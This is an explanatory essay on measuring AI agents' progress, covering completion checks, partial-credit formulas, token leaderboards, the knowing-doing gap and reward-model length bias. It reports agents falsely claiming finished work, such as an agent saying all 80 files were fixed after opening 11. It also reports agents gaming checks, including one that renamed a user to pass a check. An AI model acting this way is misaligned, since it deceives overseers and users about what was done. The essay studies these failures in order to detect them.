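Some reports are false. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, relays a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a user gave Claude Code 80 files to check and fix. The agent supplied a full report saying all 80 were done, but it had opened only 11. This is a second-hand account of one user's experience, but it describes a problem that was undetectable from the report alone and that counting the opened files would have revealed. Nolan adds that OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its Codex agent sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks. The AI Village's agents made similar claims about benchmarks they hadn't run.

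Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure how often agents make claims that their logs don't support. They used a model to check each claim against the log, and it classified 35.3% as unsupported. They then coded 99 of the model's decisions by hand. The model had found support for 67% of these claims, but the hand coding found it for only 36%. Agreement was so low (Cohen's kappa was 0.185) that they drew no conclusion from the 35.3% figure. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model had accepted a claim that the hand coding marked as unsupported. Anyone who uses a judge model to check agents' reports should first test it for the same leniency.

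A quick way to check an agent's report is to look for the tool call that produced or verified each claimed result. Among the hand-coded claims, one agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only run text searches through the test files. Another reported creating a pull request, a proposal to merge new code, when it had only inspected existing material.

An agent's own tests are better evidence of progress than its prose, but weaker evidence than one might hope. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 73 tasks that each required building a software feature in two to ten stages. Hidden tests checked every stage, and the agents never learned the results. The hidden tests of a stage's new behaviour passed 52.7% of the time when the agent finished the stage with its own tests passing, and 45.2% of the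 time when it finished with its own tests failing.

The hidden tests seem to have been fair. In a sample of 60 stages where the agent's tests passed and the hidden ones failed, the specifications stated or implied the requirement in 46 cases, and the existing code implied it in the other 14. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agents said the failure was unrelated to their work or older than it. They had checked this by running the same test on the stage's starting code in only 23 of those 321.

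The agent's text can still be useful to a reviewer. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) had review agents look for faults in 339 pieces of agent-written code. Reviewers that saw only the code found 23.0% of the known faults on average, and those that also had the full trajectory found 25.9%. Reviewers given an organized map linking the trajectory to evidence found 30.4%. In one case, the coding agent had written that its change would preserve users' custom settings, which gave the reviewer a specific claim to test, and the reviewer found that it was wrong.

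### Writing the checks before the run

A better approach is to decide beforehand what the finished task looks like and to test for that. Suppose the job is to add a password reset to a website. The person who wants it could write eight checks before the agent starts:

| | Check | Needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A registered address receives a reset email | – |
| 2 | The link in the email opens a form | 1 |
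| 3 | The new password works | 2 |
| 4 | The old password stops working | 3 |
| 5 | The link stops working after an hour | 2 |
| 6 | The link stops working after one use | 3 |
| 7 | An unregistered address gets the same reply on screen as a registered one | 1 |
| 8 | A sixth request within an hour sends no email | 1 |

Each check tests the task state. The first submits an address and inspects a test inbox, so adding a file called EMAIL_DESIGN.md or a sentence to a report can't make it pass.

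The agent shouldn't write all the checks, because it would then carry any misunderstanding of the task into both the code and its tests. Wang and colleagues found that even when an agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion, the hidden tests passed only 54.9% of the time. But writing checks after the run makes it tempting to test whatever the agent built instead of what the task required.

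Evaluators should run the checks once before the agent starts. On the untouched website, checks 5 to 8 might pass, because a link that doesn't exist can't be used twice and a site without a reset page sends no sixth email. An agent that did nothing would then get half marks. Wang and colleagues avoid this by accepting a test of new behaviour only if it fails on the code before the reference change and passes afterwards. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, lets a check have prerequisites and counts the check as failed if any of them fails. The last column of the table copies this method.

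The website's existing tests belong in a separate group because, as on SWE-bench Verified, whatever worked before has to keep working. Passing them doesn't count as progress, but the job isn't finished if one fails.

The agent's plan is a poor substitute for such a list. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average, and that how far an agent strayed from its plan didn't predict whether the developer later had to change the code (odds ratio 1.00). An agent that has completed nine of its ten planned steps may therefore be no closer to finishing than one that dropped its plan after the third.

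Good checks take work to write. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) reports that 20 people spent about 3,000 hours building 175 office tasks with automatic checks, or roughly 17 hours per task. That time includes creating the simulated company's data, and a person delegating one job needs much less. But for a ten-minute job, looking at the result is still quicker than writing checks for it.

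### Formulas for partial progress

With a list of checks, the simplest score is whether all of them pass. This is the right measure of finished work, but it gives zero both to an agent that missed one detail and to an agent that never started. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, introduced a progress rate to distinguish them. They divided each task into $K$ subgoals and recorded, after every step, the largest share of them that any state so far had matched:

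$$r_t=\max_{0\le i\le t}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(s_i,g_k)$$

Here $s_i$ is the state after step $i$, $g_k$ is a subgoal, and $f$ is 1 if the state matches the subgoal and 0 if it doesn't. For the household task of putting a clean egg in the microwave, the subgoals are to open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises the rate from 0 to 0.25. Because the formula keeps the maximum, the rate never falls, even if the agent later ruins its own work.

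Xu and colleagues gave each checkpoint a number of points and reserved half the score for finishing:

$$S_{\text{partial}}=0.5\cdot\frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}}+0.5\cdot S_{\text{full}}$$

$S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 if every checkpoint passes and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns 90% of the points on a task scores 0.45, and earning the last 10% raises its score to 1. The best agent tested, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. The formula implies that it earned 48.3% of the points overall, and about 26% of the points on the tasks it didn't finish.

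Most 2026 benchmarks still use checkpoints, but they differ in how they treat the order of steps and work that is later lost. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim, that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. It scores only the final state, against an average of 27 checkpoints per task that can be met in any order, so work the agent has undone earns nothing. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the partial credit but completed 20.6% of the tasks. On the longest tasks, agents still earned partial credit but completed none.

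Wang and colleagues check every stage as well as the final code, and their results show why both checks are needed. The agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs, but the whole feature worked at the end in only 28.5%. Checking only the last stage would also have been misleading, since 69 of the 273 runs that passed it failed the test of the whole feature.

The way checks are grouped can change the score a lot. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) tests web agents on organizing knowledge and reports three kinds of partial credit alongside the strict success rate. In a hypothetical task with two checkpoints, an agent might get the first checkpoint's only step right and three of the second's nine steps right. Averaging the two checkpoint scores gives about 67%, while counting all ten steps equally gives 40%.

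| Measure | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Every step must be right | 0% |
| Successful checkpoints | Share of checkpoints with every step right | 50% |
| Checkpoint fraction | Average of the share right within each checkpoint | 67% |
| Step fraction | Share of all ten steps that are right | 40% |

All four describe the same work. A person who compares agents should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results.

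*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) uses a judge model to check each subgoal and includes a measure that takes the best progress out of $k$ attempts. If three attempts reach 25%, 50% and 100%, the measure gives 100%, although the average is 58%. That score fairly describes what the agent can do at its best, but a user who runs it once will usually get less progress.

### What to record while the agent works

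A final score can't show when the agent stopped making progress. To find that point, a program can run the checks on a copy of the work every ten minutes or after each saved change. When a check passes for the first time, the program records the time and the money spent so far.

Some checks that pass during a run will later fail, so the final count should include only those that still pass at the end. TRACEPROBE makes a similar distinction between file changes that survive and those the agent reverts. The earlier passes are still worth recording, because a check that passed and then failed shows where the agent lost progress.

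Information is harder to count as progress, because its value shows only when the agent uses it. Some benchmarks specify in advance what the agent needs to find. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), for example, scores whether the agent retrieved the necessary evidence, such as a calendar entry, separately from whether it produced the required output. This credits good research even when the final result is poor, but it also credits an agent that finds the calendar entry and then ignores it.

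For a single run, it's easier to work backwards. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates the users of coding agents, includes instructions for reading a recorded coding session that start with how the session ended and what the user kept, redid or reverted.

### Two agents on the same job

Suppose agents A and B each attempt the password reset. All the numbers here are invented. Agent A writes 40 pages of analysis, design documents and status reports, and agent B writes 2 pages of notes. A page is about 700 tokens.

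Agent A passes check 1 after 50 minutes, having spent $4. At 90 minutes the form opens and check 2 passes, but the agent then breaks the page by rewriting it to match its own design document. No other check passes before the run ends at 240 minutes. Later actions draw on 3 of its 40 pages.

Agent B passes no checks for the first 45 minutes. It reads the existing login code and finds two functions, one at 10 minutes and one at 25, that it then uses in its first edit. Checks pass at 45, 55, 70, 95, 120 and 150 minutes, and the run ends at 180. The agent uses one of its two pages.

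| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pages written | 40 | 2 |
| Output tokens | 50,000 | 35,000 |
| Cost | $20 | $15 |
| Checks that passed at any time | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Checks passing at the end | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Checks per dollar | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Longest stretch without progress | 190 minutes, $16 | 30 minutes |
| Share of output tokens in unused pages | 52% | 2% |

Progress per dollar is the number of checks passing at the end divided by the cost. That is 1/20 for agent A and 6/15 for agent B, so agent B makes eight times as much progress per dollar. Counting pages per dollar instead would make agent A look 15 times as productive as agent B.

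Agent A's longest stretch without progress runs from 50 to 240 minutes, because the form that worked at 90 minutes didn't last. For agent B, counting only checks would make the longest stretch 45 minutes, the time it spent reading at the start. Counting the two functions it found during that reading as progress shortens the longest stretch to 30 minutes. Otherwise, the measure would have flagged the most useful reading in the run as time without progress.

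The share of unused text is about 52% for agent A (37 pages, or 25,900 of its 50,000 output tokens) and 2% for agent B (one page, or 700 of 35,000). The true waste is probably larger, since the scaffold may also send old text back to the model on every later pass. This is the least exact of the three measures because deciding whether an action used a page takes judgment.

The 2024 formulas score the two runs differently. AgentBoard's progress rate gives agent A 25%, including credit for the form it broke, and agent B 75%. With equal points for every check, TheAgentCompany's formula gives them 6% and 38%. Neither agent has finished, and passing six of eight checks can be worth much less than three quarters of the job. If agent B's two failures are checks 5 and 6, its reset links never expire and work repeatedly, so nobody should put the feature online.

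Progress per dollar also needs the absolute result beside it, as the costs in *OSWorld 2.0* show. The last two columns follow from the benchmark's published averages:

| Model | Cost per task | Partial score | Tasks completed | Partial points per dollar | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $72.40 | 54.8% | 20.6% | 0.8 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $33.60 | 48.9% | 18.2% | 1.5 | $185 |
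| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | 49.5% | 13.0% | 1.9 | $196 |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | 22.3% | 4.6% | 9.3 | $52 |

MiniMax M3 is easily the best on both partial points per dollar and cost per completed task, yet it fails more than 95% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 earns more partial points per dollar than Claude Opus 4.7 but costs more per completed task. Partial points cost less to earn because the early checkpoints are easier than the last ones, so a ranking based on them can favour agents that start many tasks and finish few.

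### How progress measures go wrong

Milestones can reward one route to a goal over others. If the egg is already on the kitchen counter, an agent that sensibly leaves the fridge closed would miss a quarter of AgentBoard's credit. AgentBoard dealt with this by editing about 5% of its problems so that each goal had only one sequence of subgoals. Someone with a real task can't change the task to fit the milestones, but can phrase the milestones as results, such as "the egg is clean", and accept them in any order. *CirrusBench* (2026), which is based on cloud customer service, scores the share of subtasks an agent resolves and separately credits it for subtasks it was able to skip.

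Agents can also pass a check without completing the task it is meant to verify. In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, the agent couldn't find the right person to ask on the company's chat system, so it renamed another user to that person's name. In an example from *OSWorld 2.0*, a task asks for the shortest walking route, but a driving route would pass if the check looked only at the waypoints. The benchmark's developers searched for such loopholes by reviewing tasks by hand, having coding agents write adversarial tests, and reading trial runs. They also looked for checks that reject correct work over harmless formatting differences.

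Keeping the exact checks hidden from the agent makes them harder to game. The agent still needs to know every requirement they test, or it will fail for reasons it couldn't have foreseen. Wang and colleagues dropped five candidate tasks because the final tests required behaviour that wasn't in the specifications. For the password reset, the agent could see written descriptions of the eight requirements but not the addresses and passwords that the checks use. If several checks start passing at once, the change that made them pass is worth reading.

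When the product is text, the checks have to cover its content, not its length. For a report comparing energy prices in 12 countries, they might cover whether each country has a figure, whether the cited source contains that figure, and whether the ranking follows from the table. If the answer is unknown in advance, as when the user asks why sales fell, the checks can cover whether the agent has used data to confirm or rule out specific explanations.

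A program can do some of this measurement, but a judge model often has to do the rest. *OSWorld 2.0* has judges answer yes-or-no checklists instead of giving an overall grade. It accepted a judge's instructions only if the judge could reliably tell correct results from plausible wrong ones, and it limited judges to 11.5% of the total score. Judges would determine much more of a report's score, so the judge leniency in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's failed validation is a serious concern.

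An agent waiting on slow work, such as a three-hour video export or a long training job, can look idle because it passes no checks in the meantime. In *OSWorld 2.0*, 13.9% of all actions were waits. Recording cost as well as time helps distinguish waiting from unproductive work. Agent A spent $16 during its 190 minutes without progress, whereas an agent waiting for an export should spend very little. Checking the outside process is better still. For example, if the exported file stopped growing an hour ago, the agent has no reason to keep waiting.

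Some work also shows no results until late because all the parts have to fit together first. An agent that replaces a website's database might pass no checks for hours and then pass most of them at once. Smaller milestones, such as a copy of the data that matches the original, help. Where none exist, a long stretch without progress, like a search loop, is a reason to read that part of the trajectory rather than stop the run.

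### Organizations that count tokens

In 2026, several large companies did the opposite and ranked employees by how many tokens their AI tools used. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard covering more than 85,000 workers, with titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* estimates that these tokens would have cost $900 million at list prices, and perhaps more than $100 million after discounts. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after the press reported on it.

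At Amazon, employees reportedly ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar ranking. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Amazon had told employees the ranking wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but several suspected managers were watching it anyway.

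These press reports rely partly on anonymous employees and don't establish what share of the tokens was wasted. The leaderboards also may not have been meant to measure productivity. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) explains that supporters of such leaderboards wanted to get sceptical developers to use AI at all, and one long-serving Meta engineer suspected that Meta's had the same purpose. A token count is a reasonable measure of use. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, also linked token use to productivity, saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was 5 to 10 times as productive. But an engineer with more good ideas will also have more work to give to agents, so this example can't show that the tokens produced the gain.

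Counting lines of code wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent can add lines as easily as pages. Spending caps don't solve it either. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T were limiting employees' AI use by June 2026. A cap would have stopped agent A earlier, but it might also have stopped agent B before its sixth check.

The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that Amazon dropped its ranking and now tracks "normalized deployments", meaning AI-generated code that is useful. This is much closer to counting changes that survive, although employees could presumably split one useful change into several deployments if the new number became a target too. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* reports that Amazon also told its engineers, in guidelines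 published on October 27, 2026, that using more tokens isn't the same as delivering more value.

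## Testing whether the agent knew what to do and failed to do it

Progress measures can show that a run has stalled, but not why. The agent working on auth.ts may never have found the faulty comparison, in which case it needs information, a better tool or a person's help. Or it may have described the right edit in three successive plans without making it. It then needs to be prompted to act, and more information may only lead it to write more.

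The knowing-doing gap is the difference between how often a model states the right action and how often it takes that action. If an agent names the right edit in nine of ten trials and makes it in four, the gap is 50 percentage points. To measure the gap, researchers need a task where they can work out the right action at each step, and they have to score the model's statement and its action separately. They should also report how often a correct statement was followed by the correct action, because the gap can be zero even if the two never occur in the same trial. This would happen if an agent named the right edit in five of ten trials and made it only in the other five.

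### Right calculations, wrong buttons

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used a multi-armed bandit task to measure the gap between knowing what to do and doing it. The model chooses among coloured buttons, or "arms". Each button gives a random reward around its own fixed average, which the model doesn't know. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible, so it has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better.

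The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule handles this by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each button's average reward. In a simple version that appears in the paper's training examples, a button with average reward $\bar{x}$ after $n$ presses gets the score

$$\text{UCB}=\bar{x}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}}$$

and a button that nobody has pressed gets an infinite score. The rule is to press the button with the highest score. Here is an invented example with three arms:

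| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Green | 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Blue | 0 | – | – | Infinite |

The next press should be blue. If blue gives no reward, its score becomes 1.00 and the press after that should be green, even though red has the best average.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model from 2024, to write out the UCB rule, calculate every button's score and then act on the result. They ran 64 games of 50 presses. A calculation counted as correct if it put the right button on top, even if the numbers were slightly off. A press counted as optimal if it hit the button with the highest true score, and as greedy if it hit the highest-scoring button among those already tried. In the example, blue is optimal, green is greedy and red is neither. The paper's 2026 conference version includes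 the full breakdown of decisions:

| | Optimal press | Greedy press | Other press | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 21.6% | 58.1% | 10.6% | 90.3% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.6% | 7.2% | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The model identified the right button in about 90% of decisions and pressed it in 22%, a gap of 68 points. After a correct calculation, it pressed the right button only 24% of the time. (The paper's text puts the share of correct calculations at 87%, but the cells add up to 90%.)

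The experiment is good evidence that the model was biased against untried options, but weaker evidence that it couldn't act on its reasoning in general. The best button tried so far can differ from the best button overall only while some button is untried, so every greedy press was a failure to try something new. A model that never presses blue repeats that mistake at every step, and each repetition adds to the gap.

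Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train smaller versions of Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The models received the reward from the button they pressed, and a penalty for replies that contained no valid choice. Training brought both models' rewards closer to what they would have earned by always pressing the best button. In games with ten buttons, training raised the share of buttons that the 2-billion-parameter model tried from about 40% to about 50%, and a bonus for pressing untried buttons raised it to 70%.

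The paper concludes that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers measured the gap on the 27-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller ones. The smaller models' better results could come from better calculations, from acting on those calculations more often, or from both.

A simpler change, which needed no training, was to make the models try every button once at the start. Gemma 2 27B then came close to the UCB rule's performance, so it could choose well among buttons it had tried. The 2026 version also reports similar biases in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, but these are old models too, so the 68-point gap is weak evidence about an agent in late 2026.

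### Hidden problems and weekly orders

Newer models reliably noticed problems in a more realistic task but often handled them badly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had four models order stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. The business is affected by six conditions that the agent can't observe directly: demand, the supplier's health, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of a canal. The agent sees only symptoms, such as waiting times at the port. Each week it must write down its reasons and place an order, which can be for zero units.

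To score what the agent knew, a second model read its reasons and listed the problems they named. To score what it did, Deb and Krishnan compared its total cost with the costs of two automatic policies in the same scenario. The weaker policy tops up stock to a fixed level and ignores every symptom. The stronger one calculates the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and chooses the cheapest of a few actions. An agent's skill score is

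$$\text{skill}=\frac{C_{\text{fixed rule}}-C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{fixed rule}}-C_{\text{reference}}}$$

where $C$ is total cost. In one scenario, the fixed rule cost $9,101, the stronger policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives a skill of 0.26. Zero means no better than ignoring the symptoms, and one means as good as the stronger policy.

The stronger policy gets only the weekly readings that the agent gets, so that the comparison doesn't count missing information as bad decisions. For instance, a real canal closure and a false alarm look identical in their first week. A policy with access to the canal's true state would prepare for the closure and ignore the false alarm, which no agent could match using the readings alone. The stronger policy still has an advantage, because it is given the exact probabilities with which problems start and end, while the agent gets a description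 in words.

| Model | Problems named | Skill | Correctly diagnosed weeks in which stock ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% |

The models named nearly the same share of problems, usually within a week of their start, but two of them did worse on average than the rule that ignores symptoms. Noticing problems therefore can't explain much of the difference in cost between models.

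Deb and Krishnan don't measure how much of an agent's losses came from failing to infer a problem and how much from failing to act on it, but their counts allow a rough split of the weeks in which stock ran out while at least one problem was active. Depending on the model, about 84% to 89% of those shortages came in weeks when the agent had correctly named a problem. But sea freight takes three weeks, so a shelf can be empty because of an order the agent placed before the problem began. Severe problems are also easier to notice and harder to survive. The count leaves out overspending, which seems to account for much of the money Grok and DeepSeek lost.

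An agent can also identify a problem correctly and still choose the wrong response. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 had been out of stock for two weeks and correctly identified the port congestion, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were already on their way. Those units were stuck behind the congestion. The agent acted on its own conclusion, which was wrong, so this looks more like a reasoning error than a failure to act. DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 units when demand was about 20 a week and 117 were already in transit.

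GPT-5.4 comes closer to knowing what to do and failing to do it. In 87% of the scenarios with a spike in freight prices, it never used the option to lock in a rate, although it mentioned the spikes in its written reasons. It still had the highest skill of the four models, so some of the measures it skipped may not have been worth taking.

The same distinction matters when a reviewer reads a coding agent's plan. The plan shows that the agent knew what to do only if it contains a specific action, such as "Convert the expiry time to milliseconds before comparing it," and not just a diagnosis, such as "The expiry check is wrong."

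### Dividing the loss between belief and action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, do attempt the division that STOCKTAKE leaves out. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open OpenAI model, move through a nine-by-nine grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate from the model's internal activity where it took itself to be and whether it had the key. They also inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. With both estimates, they could divide the expected loss from a move into two parts:

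$$\Delta = R + I$$

$R$, the belief-action gap, is what the agent loses by not making the best move given its estimated belief. $I$ is what it could gain beyond that best move by knowing its exact situation. Suppose the best move given its belief is worth 0.8 on average, but the agent makes one worth 0.5. Then $R$ is 0.3. If the agent would have averaged 0.9 by knowing its exact situation, $I$ is 0.1 and the total loss is 0.4.

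| Decisions | Total loss | Not acting on belief ($R$) | Not knowing the situation ($I$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before reasoning | 0.681 | 0.467 (69%) | 0.214 (31%) |
| All, after reasoning | 0.582 | 0.268 (46%) | 0.314 (54%) |
| Situations new to the probes, after reasoning | 0.670 | 0.199 (30%) | 0.472 (70%) |

"Before reasoning" means that the researchers made the model move immediately. Letting it reason first cut the loss from not acting on its beliefs by 43%, so reasoning does not always merely delay or replace action.

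The percentages themselves are not very reliable. The prompt shows the whole grid, so the model has the information it needs to locate itself, and much of $I$ may reflect the probes' failure to read its belief. In situations new to them, the probes identified the exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. The estimate of what the model valued predicted 29.2% of its moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves.

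In experiments that bear more directly on planning loops, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning text at many points and forced it to choose a move. In the median decision, the preferred move stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning. A long stretch of reasoning therefore doesn't show that the model is still undecided.

They also gave the model reasoning from a different situation that had led to a different move. The model assigned that move a probability of 60% to 67%, compared with 13% to 17% for the move it had originally made in the current situation. Text already in the context can strongly influence the next action, even when that text doesn't fit the situation. A context full of an agent's own plans may influence the agent similarly, though the model in this experiment didn't have the option of writing another plan.

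### Giving the model the plan

Another way to test execution separately from knowledge is to give the model everything it needs to know. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of common words, each with an assigned number. On each turn they supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because they supplied both the plan (the sequence of words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), the task tested only execution.

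Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Small error rates add up quickly over a long task. If every step succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of a flawless run falls to one half after about

$$H=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

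steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

In practice, accuracy also fell as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the earlier answers contained more errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't have this problem. Removing older turns helped a model that didn't reason first, but that works in this task because the next step needs only the latest total.

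Reasoning also increased how many steps a model could carry out in one turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. The larger non-reasoning models managed no more than six without writing out their steps. These results are from 2025, and the agents of late 2026 are considerably stronger.

The models in this study had the right plan and acted on it, but made mistakes. A coding agent with the same problem would edit the right line incorrectly. It would need tests and a chance to correct itself.

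### What applies to an agent that never acts

All four experiments force the model to act, so it can't write another plan instead. In the bandit task, a reply without a valid choice triggers a random press. STOCKTAKE doesn't advance to the next week without an order, the grid task requires one of four moves, and Sinha and colleagues require a total on every turn. The results show wrong actions, sometimes after correct reasoning, but they don't measure how often agents plan endlessly.

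A correct statement in a trajectory is weak evidence that the right action will follow. For example, some coding agents made no edit even after their own checks showed that a requirement was violated.

*PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) connects the gap more directly to endless searching in small agents that answer questions about scientific papers. Such an agent may correctly identify the section likely to contain the answer but then repeat the same search elsewhere, or it may keep searching when it already has enough evidence. The researchers suggest that the knowing-doing gap causes this, and they train agents to draft a plan and follow it, which made the agents more efficient. But a trained agent could search less for other reasons, so the improvement doesn't establish that the gap was the cause.

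### The fresh-context test

For a single stalled run, a reviewer can test whether the agent's own plan is enough to produce an action:

1. Pause the run and copy the task state, so that the test can't affect the real work.
2. Start a new context with the same model, settings and tools. Include the user's request and the stalled agent's latest plan, word for word.
3. Ask for only the next action, as a single tool call.
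4. Run that call on the copy. See whether it changes the task state or fetches information that the plan needs. Another call to update_plan doesn't count.
5. Repeat the test about ten times from the same starting point, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt.

The reviewer shouldn't tidy up the plan, since any correction would add knowledge that the agent may not have had.

The test changes two things at once, because it removes the old history and explicitly asks for an action. A reviewer can separate them by making the same request in a copy of the old context. A third version, with a fresh context but no plan, shows whether the model could have found the action without it. These invented results, each out of ten attempts, show how to read the comparison:

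| Fresh context with plan | Old context, same request | Fresh context without plan | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 useful actions | 2 | 3 | The plan contained the answer, but something in the old context kept the agent from using it |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | The plan contained the answer, and the agent only needed a direct request for an action |
| 9 | 2 | 9 | The old context is a problem, but the model can find the action without the plan |
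| 2 | 2 | 2 | The agent lacks the answer or can't carry it out |

If all three versions fail, the reviewer can give the agent the exact edit, much as Sinha and colleagues supplied both plan and knowledge. If the agent then makes the edit, it probably hadn't known what to change. If it still doesn't, the cause may be its tools, its standing instructions or the model itself.

The evidence for this test is indirect. Sinha and colleagues showed that removing old turns can improve execution, and Okcu and colleagues showed, by transplanting reasoning, that text in the context affects the next action. Neither experiment involved a stalled agent. If an agent performs differently in the old and fresh contexts, the test also can't show whether the length of the history or its content caused the difference.

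Even if a new agent acts on the plan in a fresh context, the plan may be wrong. If the plan wrongly places the bug in session.ts, the new agent may edit that file without hesitation, so the reviewer has to check the result against the task as well as the plan. If the plan is vague, the new agent has to find the bug itself, so its success would be weak evidence of what the old agent knew.

The old context may also contain a good reason for not acting. If the user said halfway through the run not to edit auth.ts until after a release, an agent that sees only the original request and the plan will probably edit it. Before concluding that the stalled agent failed to act, the reviewer should search its trajectory for later instructions, refused permissions and unanswered questions.

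## Testing the explanation from training rewards

When a fresh copy of a stalled agent gets the exact edit to make and still doesn't make it, the cause may lie in the model, and so in its training. A common explanation is that developers rewarded text that reads well, and models learned to write plans and reports as a result. The argument has four premises:

1. Human raters, and the reward models that learn from them, favour long, orderly text that looks thorough.
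2. Training on their scores makes models produce such text.
3. The habit carries over from chat answers to agent work.
4. The graders of agent work often see the agent's report and not the task state, so they don't correct the habit.

Nolan quotes a short version of this explanation from Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, who says that graders were biased towards longer responses and models learned to keep going. Good evidence supports the claims about length, though most of it comes from small models from 2023 and 2024. There is much less evidence about agents.

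### Length and reward scores

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) measured how closely reward models' scores track the length of answers. It used three datasets of paired answers, with the better answer in each pair labelled. In WebGPT, which contains general questions, people chose the better answer. In Stack, which contains technical questions, upvotes determined which answer was better. In RLCD, a set of dialogues, a language model generated both the better and the worse replies.

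The correlation between an answer's length and its reward score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Longer answers were only slightly more likely to be labeled as better, so the reward models seem to have amplified a small bias in the labels.

To see what else the reward models had learned, the researchers balanced the data so that people preferred longer answers no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, the correlation with length vanished, but the new reward model picked the answer people preferred only 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5%. Guessing would get 50%, so most of what the original model had learned about people's preferences was length. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, which suggests that the original model there had learned more about other qualities.

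These experiments support the part of the first premise about length. Singhal and colleagues didn't vary headings or layout, and they didn't ask anyone to choose between a polished plan and a finished job.

*λ-GRPO* (2025) still describes a strong length bias in nearly all modern methods of this kind of training, although it doesn't separate the raters' preferences from faults in the training formulas. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described Claude Opus 4.7 as quite verbose and said this makes it smarter on hard problems. Anthropic used training, among other tools, to make it less verbose. Training may therefore have pushed a current model toward both longer and shorter responses.

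### What models learn from the scores

Singhal and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter models on the reward scores. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

Longer answers might simply be better, so the researchers grouped answers whose lengths differed by at most 20 tokens and compared scores within each group before and after training. If answers of about 120 tokens score the same both times, but the model writes more answers of 230 tokens, the whole gain comes from length. Within groups, only 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

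They also replaced the reward model with a formula that measured nothing but length:

$$R=1-\left|\frac{\text{length}}{L}-1\right|$$

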